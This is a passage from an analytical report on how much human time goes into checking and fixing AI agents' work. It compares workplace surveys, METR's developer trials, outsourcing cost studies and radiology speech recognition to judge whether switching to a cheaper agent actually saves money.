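*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this problem will grow. Its model compares the cost of having an AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power and data keep lowering the cost of doing the task. The cost of verifying the result depends on the checker's pay and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. A programmer sees some mistakes within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

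As the gap between the two costs grows, more tasks enter what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where an AI can do the work cheaply but nobody can afford to check it. A company that uses the work anyway keeps the savings and passes part of the risk on to others, so skipping the check is rational for the company, as it was for Huang's worker. Skilled checkers may also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over.

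Low prices can add to the work of checking even if the cheap agent is just as reliable as the expensive one. A company that spends $500 a year on a hundred supplier reports at $5 each could buy a thousand at 50 cents. If the manager takes 40 minutes to read each one, reading time rises from 67 hours to 667. The company will probably not find the extra 600 hours, so most of the new reports will go out unread.

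However, the argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't measure what checking costs or whether that cost is falling. Part of their conclusion follows from their definition of human verification, which excludes any check once software can do it, such as running a program's tests. The remaining checks are slow and expensive because the definition excludes the others. A buyer needs to know how much checking remains, which can't be estimated from the model.

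Catalini and colleagues' cost of verification also ignores how often the agent fails. In Lijo's model, people can safely check less as agents improve, and below some failure rate they should stop checking. Catalini and colleagues do allow for agents that do what people intend, whose unchecked work is harmless, and they say safety research and careful design can keep agents closer to those intentions. But in their equations, more computing power only widens the gap between what agents can do and what people can check, and never makes the agents' work more accurate. That seems too pessimistic, given how far failure rates on office tasks have already dropped.

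Some evidence suggests that better tools can help human checkers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI's help to judge whether statements were accurate. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own judgement was right, and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Other kinds of help were more useful when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. These accuracy figures don't show whether people also worked faster. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better display helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them.

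Having a second AI do the checking would save far more time. Lijo's 540 AI sessions, which either drafted or checked briefs, cost $9.27 in total at list prices, or less than two cents each. When the AI reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure every time. Human time may therefore be less of a limit than Catalini and colleagues suppose for work that software can compare with a reliable record.

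In another part of the experiment, Sonnet checked drafts by Haiku 5.5, a cheaper Claude model, and found nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, but the difference was only pennies, far less than the cost of even a minute of an operator's time.

Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker can share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so its approval creates false confidence. People can also rely too much on the checker. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, participants who saw a second AI's verdict on an answer were worse at detecting errors. Lijo's reviewer and drafters were all Claude models, and the reviewer still caught every error it looked for. But Lijo had planted those errors himself, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice a mistake it would have made too.

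## How many hours go into supervising AI at work, and whose are they?

Researchers have mostly measured supervision in ordinary jobs by asking workers how much they do. A survey can reach thousands of people, but the result depends on what they remember and what the question counts as supervision.

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. The workers surveyed spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI usable and said AI saved them about 11 hours. A survey for the automation company Zapier found that workers spend 4.5 hours a week revising and redoing AI output (Boulette, 2026, *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop*). Workday's *Beyond Productivity* estimates that fixing poor output cancels 37% of the time AI saves. Workday (2026) rounded this up to "nearly 40%" in a January press release. The largest survey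 is BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), in which 52% of respondents agreed that AI had increased the time they spend reviewing and correcting its output.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues | 6,000 full-time workers in the US, UK and Australia who mostly work on computers | December 2025 to January 2026 | Time spent briefing AI, checking it, fixing it and cleaning up | 6.4 hours a week |
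| Zapier | 1,100 US AI users at companies with at least 250 staff | 13–14 November 2025 | Time spent revising or redoing AI output | 4.5 hours a week |
| Workday | 3,200 AI users at companies with at least $100 million in revenue | November 2025 | Time spent fixing poor AI output from other people, divided by time saved | 37% |
| BCG | 11,749 office workers, managers and leaders in 14 markets | Published June 2026 | Whether AI has increased time spent reviewing and correcting its output | 52% agree |

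All four sponsors sell something that a company alarmed by these numbers might buy. Glean, which runs the institute behind the Work AI Index, sells a workplace AI platform and blames much of the problem on AI tools that lack context about the company. Zapier recommends "orchestration" software, which it sells. Workday recommends investing in staff and sells software for managing them, while BCG sells advice on reorganising work. The numbers may still be right, but the sponsors have little reason to choose questions that would produce small ones.

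### What the hours include

Hinds and colleagues call the work "botsitting". Of the 6.4 hours, workers spent 2.3 giving the AI context, 2.2 checking its output and 1.7 debugging, which means finding out what went wrong and trying again. They spent the remaining 0.2 hours cleaning up and switching between tools. These categories are close to the instructing, checking, correcting and cleaning up that make up supervision.

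Zapier's figure of 4.5 hours leaves out the time spent briefing the AI. Without that time, the Work AI Index total falls from 6.4 hours to 4.1, and the gap between the two surveys narrows from 1.9 hours to 0.4.

However, Zapier's average of 4.5 hours a week probably doesn't describe a typical office. Staff in engineering, IT and data reported 5 hours and those in finance and accounting 4.6, while none of the other eight functions averaged more than 3.9. Sales and customer support staff averaged 3. If those ten functions cover everyone in the survey, more than half the respondents must have worked in the top two.

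In the Work AI Index, 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, but this cleanup takes up little of the average week. An incident typically took around 20 minutes, though some take much longer. Hinds and colleagues describe a consultant, Benjamin, who spent the rest of the day apologising after his AI scheduling agent sent three duplicate invitations to an important client.

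Workers may have already allowed for the 6.4 hours of supervision when they estimated that AI saved them 11 hours. If so, subtracting the 6.4 hours to get a net saving of 4.6 would count supervision twice. The published percentages suggest that it would. Supervision was 37% of all the time people spent with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. They spent roughly another 6.2 hours using AI to produce work, and the rest learning about tools and building agents. If the 11 hours were the time the same work would have taken without AI, people would now be spending 12.6 hours on it, and AI would be slowing them down. Yet three quarters of users said AI made them more productive.

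The 11 hours might also be a percentage converted into hours rather than a direct estimate of time saved. Workers said AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If the figure was calculated this way, it measures how much work people hand to AI and is weak evidence of how much time they get back.

Workday's 37% has a different problem. It leaves out the time operators spend checking their own agents, which is easy to miss because the report describes the figure as time lost to fixing AI's output. According to the method at the end, respondents estimated the time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output *received from others*. Workday then divided the total by the time respondents said AI saved them personally.

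That ratio could still be useful for a whole company, since one employee can save time by leaving errors for another to fix. But Workday asked people to choose from ranges and used the midpoint of each, so an answer of "one to three hours" would count as two. Workday also reports that a "highly engaged" employee loses one and a half weeks a year to fixing AI output, which is only about 1.2 hours a week over 50 working weeks.

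BCG's 52% can't be converted into hours. It is also less striking than it sounds, because nobody had to review AI output before they or their colleagues used AI, and any reviewing is therefore an increase for most users. The 25% who disagreed may be more surprising. People Matters' *Botsitting and botshitting* cites a similar figure from the employment software company Employment Hero, whose survey of 8,744 leaders and employees found that 63% of employees thought reviewing AI output had created extra work.

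### More supervision is not always a bad sign

If staff spend five hours a week correcting AI output, that does not necessarily mean the AI is poor. In the Zapier survey, workers whose employer had trained them to use AI spent 5 hours a week fixing its output, while untrained workers spent 2. The trained workers were also more likely to say AI made them more productive (94% compared with 69%). Boulette's explanation, which seems plausible, is that trained workers use AI more often and for harder work.

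The Work AI Index similarly shows that workers who said AI had improved both their speed and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on supervision, compared with 33% for those who had gained least. Short supervision times can also mean that nobody is checking. About 39% of AI users said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, and 12% said they knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong.

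The two surveys' results seem to conflict on whether giving AI more company information reduces supervision. Workers at what Hinds and colleagues call "context-rich" organisations spent 9% less of their AI time on supervision. In the Zapier survey, workers whose AI had access to prepared company information spent about 5 hours a week fixing output, compared with about 3 for those whose AI had little or none. Both results can be true if workers whose AI has more company information also use it much more, because supervision could then take more hours but a smaller share of their AI time. A buyer therefore needs to know the hours of supervision per task, which neither survey gives.

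Neither survey shows how supervision time varies with the model, but Hinds and colleagues compare users of four products and argue that more capable tools make workers more careless. Users of ChatGPT and Claude reported the largest productivity gains and were also the most likely to admit to passing on work they had not verified, did not understand or could not defend.

This is weak evidence about model quality. The pattern reverses between ChatGPT and Claude, since more ChatGPT users reported productivity gains (67% compared with 59%) but fewer admitted to careless use (71% compared with 92%). The average Claude user also uses four other AI tools, so an answer about careless work may concern a different product. People also choose tools to suit their jobs, and someone who writes software with Claude has different opportunities to be careless than someone who writes emails with Copilot.

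### Work passed to colleagues

The best-known estimate of how much time recipients lose comes from BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. They coined the term "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but doesn't do enough to move a task forward. Their survey of 1,150 US desk workers in August and September 2025 found that about 40% had received workslop in the previous month, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

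The researchers combined these times with the salaries people reported and arrived at a cost of $186 a month. At a company with 10,000 workers, according to Fortune (2025), the annual loss could exceed $9 million. The total can be reconstructed with the more exact figure of 41% affected, which appears in The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*:

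$186 × 12 months × 10,000 workers × 41% affected = $9.15 million a year

Without the last factor, the total would be $22.3 million, so the $186 must be the monthly cost for each worker who received workslop, even though some accounts describe it as the cost per employee. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $76 a month.

A less familiar figure from the same research changes the estimate much more. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes per instance, which it says is only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher gave the journalist Katie Jacobs nearly the same comparison.

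The 20 minutes could mean either of two things. Perhaps the sender's work is often poor and the recipient would have spent an hour and a half fixing it anyway, so AI adds only 20 minutes. Or perhaps the sender would have needed an hour and a half to do the job properly. In that case, the sender has saved most of that time and the recipient has lost nearly two hours, mostly doing work that has shifted from the sender. BetterUp's wording fits the second reading better, and Liebscher's fits the first.

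Under either reading, the extra cost to the company is about 18% of the $9.15 million, because 20 minutes is 18% of 111 minutes. That comes to about $1.65 million a year, or $34 a month for each affected worker. Under the second reading, the company should also count the time the sender spent producing the bad version. The recipient still has good reason to be annoyed, since all 111 minutes come out of their day.

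Collins similarly objects in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that people also sent each other bad work before they had AI, and that someone who uses AI to produce a poor report might have written a worse one alone. This is hard to rule out because the survey question described workslop as possibly too long, hard to read, fancy or unusual in tone, which also describes many reports written by people. The 20-minute comparison partly answers Collins, but it depends on workers guessing how long a task would have taken in a situation that never happened.

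The calculation also leaves out the time senders saved when their AI-assisted work was good, which a company would have to include to judge whether AI was worthwhile. To compare two agents, the company would need to know whether recipients see more bad work from one than from the other, and BetterUp didn't ask which AI the sender had used.

In the survey, colleagues at the same level sent about 40% of workslop. Fortune reports that 18% of respondents had received it from people who report to them and 16% from managers or others above them. Managers were more likely than other staff to have received it (54% compared with 38.5%). If managers also earn more, the money saved on a junior employee's agent may go towards paying for a more senior person's time. BetterUp later extended the US research to Canada and the UK, and found that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop.

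BetterUp's time per incident is much longer than the roughly 20 minutes in the Work AI Index, and much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. The Work AI Index asked about correcting AI-assisted work in general, including small fixes, while BetterUp described work frustrating enough to remember. An operator's quick fix to a wrong date may therefore count as an incident in the Work AI Index but not in BetterUp's survey.

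### Feeling faster and being faster

These estimates all depend on people judging their own time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested how well programmers can do that. In a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI.

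The 11 hours in the Work AI Index may still be real. The developers were working on large projects they already understood, where AI helped less than it might help somebody drafting a letter. But they had just done the tasks and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Workers estimating their savings over a whole week could easily be just as far off.

People may be better at estimating the time they spend supervising AI than the time they save. METR also analysed screen recordings, in which developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-permitted tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Over a 40-hour week of such tasks, that would be 3.6 hours, not far from Zapier's 4.5. The groups were so different that the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that several hours a week is realistic for programmers.

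In October 2026, Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is measured. The published 19% is the typical proportional change in time per task. Total hours, which are what matter to a company paying by the hour, rose by 24%. For example, suppose two tasks would each take 100 minutes without AI, but with AI one takes 50 minutes and the other takes 200. The typical proportional change is zero, because one time halved and the other doubled, but the total rises from 200 minutes to 250.

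Both figures are adjusted because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly longer, according to the developers' own forecasts. Without that adjustment, total hours rose by 34%. The trial was also small, and Lijo, using a method suited to so few developers, found that the plausible range for the 19% figure just includes no slowdown.

Even a reliable average wouldn't show how often AI helped. Developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates from the data that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. A company might therefore do better to choose which tasks to give to AI than to adopt or reject it altogether.

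The data include one small sign that recipients send AI-assisted work back for more fixing. After a colleague reviewed their code, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing it when they had been allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not. The difference could be due to chance, and it doesn't include the time the reviewer spent finding the problems.

METR ran a follow-up in late 2025 and published early results in February 2026. This time, developers who returned from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, or 25% by Lijo's measure of total hours. Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and only nine of the original developers returned. METR warned that many participants avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true savings may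 have been larger.

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster doesn't isolate the effect of a better model, because the tasks also changed and the developers had gained months of practice. METR compared AI with no AI both times and never randomly assigned people to an older or newer model, so its results don't show how much time someone would lose by going back to an early-2025 model to save money. The experiments that did vary the model found much smaller effects on people's time.

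### What Danish records show

Official records are less affected by wishful thinking. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations that included teachers, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to government data on earnings and hours, and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. That is about a tenth of the saving in the Work AI Index.

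Some of the gap exists because the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than the tools people used two years later. Humlum and Vestergaard also had no product to sell and surveyed whole occupations, whereas Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards senior staff, technology companies and AI users.

The Danish survey also found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves. Some of these tasks are supervision, such as reviewing the quality of AI output or writing better prompts. Others fall to people who receive AI output, such as a teacher who has never used ChatGPT but may now spend time working out whether it wrote a pupil's essay.

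Recorded hours didn't change, but these tasks may still take time, because a salaried teacher's official hours stay the same however long the marking takes.

### When experienced people inherit the work

It is easier to see who does the extra work in open-source software, because much of the writing and reviewing happens in public. Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025) studied projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Projects produced more code, mostly because their less experienced, occasional contributors produced more. But the code needed more rework, and the core developers, the experienced people who keep a project running, did much of it. They reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

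The 6.5% increase in reviewing may not account for the whole 19% drop in writing. If reviewing takes time in proportion to the amount of code, it could do so only for developers who already spent about three times as long reviewing as writing. That may be true of some core developers. Otherwise, each review must have become slower, or they wrote less for other reasons. Xu and colleagues measured activity on the projects and did not time the developers.

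In a company, this shift could make a cheap agent look very successful. Managers can count the extra work that junior staff finish with it, but it's harder to count the work that senior colleagues no longer have time to do. The comparison is between having Copilot and not having it, though, so it doesn't show whether a better assistant would have taken less of the core developers' time.

Some of this work falls to people outside the organisation. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that when people don't verify AI-made work, the burden often shifts to the judges, teachers, clients and others who receive it. The paper contains no measurements of its own, but the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have published some.

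For several years, curl paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports appeared to be AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% had described real vulnerabilities. The project received around two reports a week. Each report occupied three or four members of its seven-person security team for at least half an hour, and sometimes for up to three hours.

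By those figures, the AI-generated reports alone took the team between 40 minutes and five hours a week. A large company could easily spare that time, but Stenberg noted that some of the team might have only three hours a week for curl, and a convincing false report could use up all three. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to send junk.

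People spend their evenings checking false reports that each cost the sender a few tokens and might win a reward. Nobody knows which models the senders used. A more expensive model might have produced fewer false reports, but the senders had no reason to pay for one.

### From hours of supervision to the cost of a cheaper agent

The surveys suggest that regular AI users spend roughly four to six and a half hours a week on supervision, depending mainly on whether writing instructions counts. Many office workers will spend less, as sales and support staff do in Zapier's figures. The time of people who receive the AI's work adds perhaps another hour, although some of the surveys may already include it. These estimates are for the AI of late 2025. Newer agents fail less often on many tasks, but people give them more to do, so the weekly total could have risen or fallen.

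This range covers total supervision, but a buyer choosing between two agents needs to know only how much that total would change. Suppose a company spends $200 a month on AI for each developer, as in Jue Wang's example, and can halve the bill by switching to a cheaper agent. At $60 an hour, the $100 saved each month pays for 100 minutes of the developer's time, or about 23 minutes a week. That saving would be canceled by a 6% increase in supervision if the developer already spends 6.4 hours a week on it, or by an increase of about 9% if the developer spends 4.5 hours.

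Those are small increases, so a buyer has good reason to look for them. But the surveys don't show whether a cheaper agent would add 6%, 60% or nothing, because none of the sponsors gave people different models for the same work, and most respondents were using several tools at once.

Surveying the same staff again after a switch to a cheaper agent wouldn't show how much reliability affects supervision either. The lower price may lead them to use AI more, which adds supervision even if the new agent is just as reliable. In the Work AI Index, 35% of people who used AI for less than a fifth of their working time reported frequent supervision, compared with 74% of those who used it for at least half.

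## What did buyers overlook when they outsourced to cheaper suppliers?

Companies faced a similar choice long before they had AI agents. They could *outsource* work, which means paying another firm to do it instead of their own staff, often because that firm pays lower wages. The buyer knows the supplier's price before signing, but learns only later how much time its own staff will spend explaining the work and checking the results. Researchers have compared the savings companies expected with the savings they got, which is more relevant to choosing a cheaper agent than a count of weekly supervision hours. Outsourcing is an imperfect comparison, because these buyers were mostly moving work away from their own staff, while a company that switches agents replaces one outside product with another.

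In economics, *transaction costs* are the costs of finding a supplier, specifying the work, monitoring it and settling what happens when it goes wrong. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market is costly. Oliver Williamson later developed the idea into a theory of when a company should buy a service rather than do the work itself. In these terms, a supplier's fee is a production cost, like the inference price, and most supervision is a transaction cost.

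*The Hidden Costs of IT Outsourcing* (Barthélemy, 2001) surveyed 50 outsourcing efforts and described four costs that managers tended to miss. Companies tried to spend as little as possible on finding a supplier and drawing up a contract, which raised their costs later. The cost of handing over the work was hard to estimate because it lasted until the supplier had fully taken over, and managers often couldn't tell when that was. Managers also overlooked the cost of managing the supplier, and they disliked planning for the cost of changing suppliers or taking the work back. MIT Sloan Management Review, which published the research, reports a failure rate of about 14%. The companies said they had believed at the start that they understood all the major costs.

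### What the supplier didn't know

*Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) gives the most detailed account of where the extra time goes. It covers six projects at one German financial company and draws on 27 interviews with the company's staff and its Indian suppliers. An extra cost was any time, effort or resources the company spent beyond its payments to the supplier. The study compares outsourced projects with one another, and the researchers deliberately chose some that had gone well and some badly, so it can't show how common high extra costs are.

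All six projects had extra costs, but the company had no record of the hours. A manager on one project described working days of 14 to 16 hours that were not included in the calculation. On another, the supplier did about 30% of the work instead of the planned 60%. "Nobody is doing the tracking," said a third manager. Dibbern and colleagues therefore had to rate each project's extra costs as low, medium or high from what people told them. One manager said that coordinating the supplier's visiting staff took three additional people, at a cost of about €600,000.

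Extra costs were highest where the supplier needed to know things that only the buyer knew. The worst case was a project to replace two systems that the company had built up over almost 30 years, which contained business rules that even the department using them had forgotten. A new web portal, which needed little knowledge of the company, had low to medium extra costs. Extra costs were lowest on a maintenance project made up mainly of standard technical upgrades, where two of the supplier's staff already knew the company's systems from earlier work.

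When suppliers lacked this knowledge, the company's staff made up for it in several ways:

- **More detailed specifications.** The web portal team drew a storyboard because the supplier's staff weren't asking questions. On the project to replace the old systems, the company's employees also took over part of the design.
- **Earlier checks.** One supplier's team worked on a document for a long time and went in completely the wrong direction, so the company started asking for partial results.
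- **Duplicate work.** On one project, employees built a version of the solution themselves, just to be able to judge whether the supplier's was right. A check like that can cost as much as doing the work.

Dibbern and colleagues found little sign of cheating, which is the main reason to monitor suppliers in Williamson's theory. The suppliers' staff tried hard but didn't understand what the company needed, so the company's employees spent far more time than planned looking for errors. The suppliers came closest to bad faith when they assigned many recent graduates and let experienced people move on, which meant the company had to explain everything again.

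The German employees often blamed Indian working culture when suppliers' staff did not ask questions. One supplier said culture was never a problem, and Dibbern and colleagues warn that their own German backgrounds may have biased the study. Inexperience could also explain much of this behaviour.

### How far savings fell short

Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring*, measured the gap between expected and achieved savings on a larger scale. Offshoring means moving work abroad, either to an outside supplier or to a company's own foreign office. Their data cover 531 cases, including IT services, call centres and engineering, at 183 American and European firms. For each case, a manager reported the firm's expected and achieved savings as percentages of total cost.

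On average, savings fell 6.7 percentage points short of what firms had expected. With that shortfall, a firm that expected to cut a $1 million cost by 30% would have saved $233,000 instead of $300,000. In 52% of cases the firm saved what it had expected, so the shortfall in the other cases averaged about 14 points.

Firms that hired outside suppliers fell short of their expected savings by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 5.3 points for firms that used their own foreign offices. The two groups saved similar amounts, but the firms that hired suppliers had expected to save more.

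For outsourced work, the shortfall was larger when the task was complex or closely tied to the buyer's own processes, and smaller when the task was standardised. It was also larger at firms that put more weight on saving labour costs, by about 2.3 points for each step on a five-point scale. This is the closest these studies come to showing that buyers who choose on price overlook more, but those buyers may only have started with higher expectations. All the factors Larsen and colleagues measured together explain just a fifth of the variation in outsourced cases.

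Experience did not reliably help buyers avoid errors. Among outsourced cases, firms with more years of offshoring made slightly smaller errors on complex tasks, but this could be due to chance. Firms that used the move to redesign how the work was done also made smaller errors on such tasks, and the evidence for this is stronger. In the German projects, the supplier's experience with that particular buyer helped, but not enough when the work depended heavily on the buyer's own systems. So a company that has used AI agents for years may still misjudge a new one on a job that depends on unwritten company knowledge.

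The average shortfall could be too high or too low. Larsen and colleagues raised it by removing the few cases in which savings beat expectations. But if most firms kept records like the German company's, much of the supervision went unrecorded and managers couldn't subtract it from their "achieved savings", which would make the shortfall look smaller than it was.

A later survey, Larsen's *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring* (2016), also counted moves that cost less than expected. It covered Danish and Swedish companies' most recent moves abroad. Of 224 moves, 27.6% cost more to carry out than expected, 60.3% cost about as much as expected and 12.1% cost less. Most involved manufacturing, and only 37% used an outside supplier, so they are less comparable to outsourced office work.

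Larsen also found that the relocated work performed worse where companies had underestimated the cost. The drop in performance was smaller when the company had clearly defined the task and its handovers in advance, and larger when the work needed constant discussion between the two sites. The same managers rated both the costs and the performance, so their general feelings about the move may explain some of the link.

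Consultants quote bigger losses. BCG's *Smart Contracting in IT Outsourcing* (2013) says that buyers can lose 30% or more of the value they were aiming for during the contracting period. This is a possible loss rather than an average, and BCG sells advice on preventing it.

### Outsourcing often saved money anyway

Larsen and colleagues report that firms achieved between 25% and 100% of the savings they had expected, so all of them still saved something. Dibbern and colleagues cite less favorable earlier research, which found that offshore outsourcing could save 20% to 50% but that about half of projects saved nothing or cost more.

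The US Department of Defense ran competitions in which private contractors bid against the government's own staff. GAO's *DOD Competitive Sourcing* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed nine of these competitions and found savings in seven, though they were smaller than projected. The estimates were rough because they usually relied on average salaries instead of the actual cost of the people doing the work, and they left out non-staff costs that made up as much as 15% of the total. The cost of running the competitions and carrying out the results also offset some of the savings in the short term.

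The department saved money whether a contractor or the in-house team won, which suggests that much of the benefit came from competition for the work. Snyder (2001) tested this with a simulation that removed the in-house team from the bidding. Contracting out still saved a lot, but significantly less than a competition that included the team. A company tempted by a cheaper agent might first ask how much it could save with its current one, for example by shortening that agent's instructions or giving it fewer tasks.

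The government also required a margin for error. According to GAO, work stayed in-house unless the contractor's offer saved at least 10% of staff costs or $10 million over the contract period, a rule meant to stop agencies from contracting out for small savings. A 10-point margin would have covered the shortfall in about three quarters of the outsourced cases that Larsen and colleagues studied, although the two percentages are measured against slightly different costs.

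### Where an agent differs from a supplier

A hidden cost affects the choice between two agents only if it differs between them, so the table's last column gives a judgement about whether a cheaper agent would increase it. None of the outsourcing studies compared a cheap supplier with an expensive one on the same work.

| Hidden cost of outsourcing | Does it carry over to AI agents? | Larger with a cheaper agent? |
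|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier and agreeing terms | Mostly not, apart from testing the agent | Probably not |
| Explaining the business and specifying the work | Yes | Yes, if it needs more detailed instructions |
| Checking the work | Yes | Yes, if it fails more often or its errors are harder to spot |
| Meetings, travel and coordinating staff | Mostly not | Probably not |
| Explaining again after people leave | Partly, when the model changes | Only if the company changes models more often |
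| Settling failures | Yes, and the buyer may bear more of the cost | Yes, if there are more failures |
| Changing supplier | Much smaller | Probably not |

The cost of missing knowledge should carry over most directly to AI agents. On one of the German company's projects, a manager estimated that 60% of the knowledge about the system was documented and the rest was in people's heads. An agent can read the documents, probably faster than any contractor, but somebody has to write down the rest.

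One advantage of written instructions over a trained contractor is that the company keeps them. On another of the German projects, the supplier's key person learned the system thoroughly and then left, and the company lost everything it had taught her. A company can give an agent the same instructions on every task and reuse most of them with the next model. Some will need changing, because a new model may misread a sentence that the old one handled well.

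An agent can also return a revised draft in minutes, whereas the German staff needed several rounds of calls and emails to settle a complicated question with colleagues in India. Early checks therefore take much less time with an agent, provided that someone looks at the partial results.

Companies can replace an agent in a day, without months of handover or a contract dispute. By contrast, a software supplier that has spent two years learning a buyer's systems can ask for more money at renewal, because the buyer would have to train a replacement. Agent vendors can raise prices too, but customers who have kept their instructions and files in a portable form can leave more easily.

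Agents are easy to replace, but the switch can happen without a transition period. Outsourcing contracts usually include one, when both sides expect problems and the buyer's staff watch closely. Employees whose tool automatically switches to a weaker model when they reach a quota don't get one, and may not have learned which mistakes that model tends to make. The handover cost Barthélemy describes was large enough for somebody to notice, but a handover to an agent may take hundreds of people a few extra minutes a day, which is easier to miss.

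Outsourcing to a supplier and using an AI agent differ most in who pays for a failure. A buyer can hold a supplier to a contract, but an agent can't owe anyone compensation, and what its seller owes depends on the terms of sale. Five of the six German projects also had a fixed price, so the supplier couldn't simply charge more when it needed another attempt, whereas a buyer who pays for an agent by the token pays for every attempt, including the failed ones.

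Even so, the contracts gave the German company only limited protection. All five fixed-price projects delivered lower quality than expected, and the company's own employees spent their time fixing the problems. The only project without quality problems was the one in which the company paid the supplier for its time, though it was also among the simplest. A company that replaces a human supplier with an agent may therefore give up less protection than it would seem from the contract.

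An agent can also repeat an error far more widely than a supplier's staff are likely to. Suppose the food company needs 1,000 supplier reports a year and 20 analysts at an outsourcing firm write 50 each. An analyst who confuses prices per hundred boxes with prices per thousand can spoil at most 50 reports. An agent that makes the same mistake could spoil every report that includes such a price, in every office that uses the agent. Once the error is noticed, one new line in the instructions may prevent it in all later reports, but the company still has to deal with the consequences of the reports it has already used.

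A cheaper agent usually leaves less room for error in estimating costs than outsourcing did. Offshore outsourcing could save 20% to 50% of the cost when it worked. In the supplier report example, the cheap agent's price is $4.50 lower, which is only about 9% of the $48 a report costs with the expensive agent, because most of that $48 pays for the manager's time. If the company misjudged the total cost by 7.9%, the average shortfall for outsourced work in Larsen and colleagues' data, it would lose $3.79 of the saving and keep 71 cents. An error of more than 10%, as in about a quarter of those cases, would turn the saving into a loss.

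## What happened when earlier automation handed correction work to its users?

When hospitals adopted speech recognition, they stopped paying for most transcription work, and their doctors took over part of it. This differed from outsourcing, where companies still paid someone to do the work.

For decades, radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, dictated their reports. A transcriptionist typed each report, and the radiologist read and signed it. With speech recognition software, the text appears immediately and the radiologist corrects it. This is closer to switching AI agents than most of the evidence so far, because hospitals replaced a service with a cheaper, less accurate one, and the same person checked the output of both.

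In 2008, Pezzullo and colleagues measured the effect of speech recognition on radiology reports at an outpatient imaging centre in Rhode Island, using 200 spine examinations. Reports took 50% longer to dictate with speech recognition, even though they were 24% shorter. Before the radiologist signed them, 90% of the speech recognition reports contained errors, compared with 10% of the typed reports. After signing, 35% of the speech recognition reports still contained errors.

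Chen, Lakhani and colleagues reported in *Letter to the Editor Re: Voice Recognition Dictation* (2009) that voice recognition added about two minutes of work per report, or 104.5 minutes a day for each radiologist. Radiologists cost $175 an hour and transcriptionists $16, so one minute of a radiologist's time cost as much as about eleven minutes of a transcriptionist's. Pezzullo and colleagues put the loss at about $76,000 a year, or $6.10 per report.

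The yearly figure can be reproduced from the radiologist's time alone:

104.5 minutes a day × $175 an hour × 250 working days = about $76,200

The loss of $6.10 per report therefore seems to leave out what the centre saved on typing. If a transcriptionist needed ten minutes per report, the net loss would be about $3.40. Speech recognition would have saved money only if typing a report took more than about 23 minutes.

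Chen and colleagues also objected that the radiologists in the study didn't use templates, which in everyday work can supply much of a routine report, and that 200 spine examinations are a narrow sample. The same issue of the journal also carried a Finnish study of more than 20,000 examinations that favoured speech recognition. The Finnish hospital's average wait for a report fell from about 25 hours to just over five, according to *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014).

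Both studies could be right, because a report that doesn't wait for a typist reaches the patient's doctor sooner, even if the radiologist spends longer on it. The Finnish hospital had also been recording dictation on cassettes, which somebody had to collect and rewind, so part of its improvement came from getting rid of the tapes.

### What the hospitals counted

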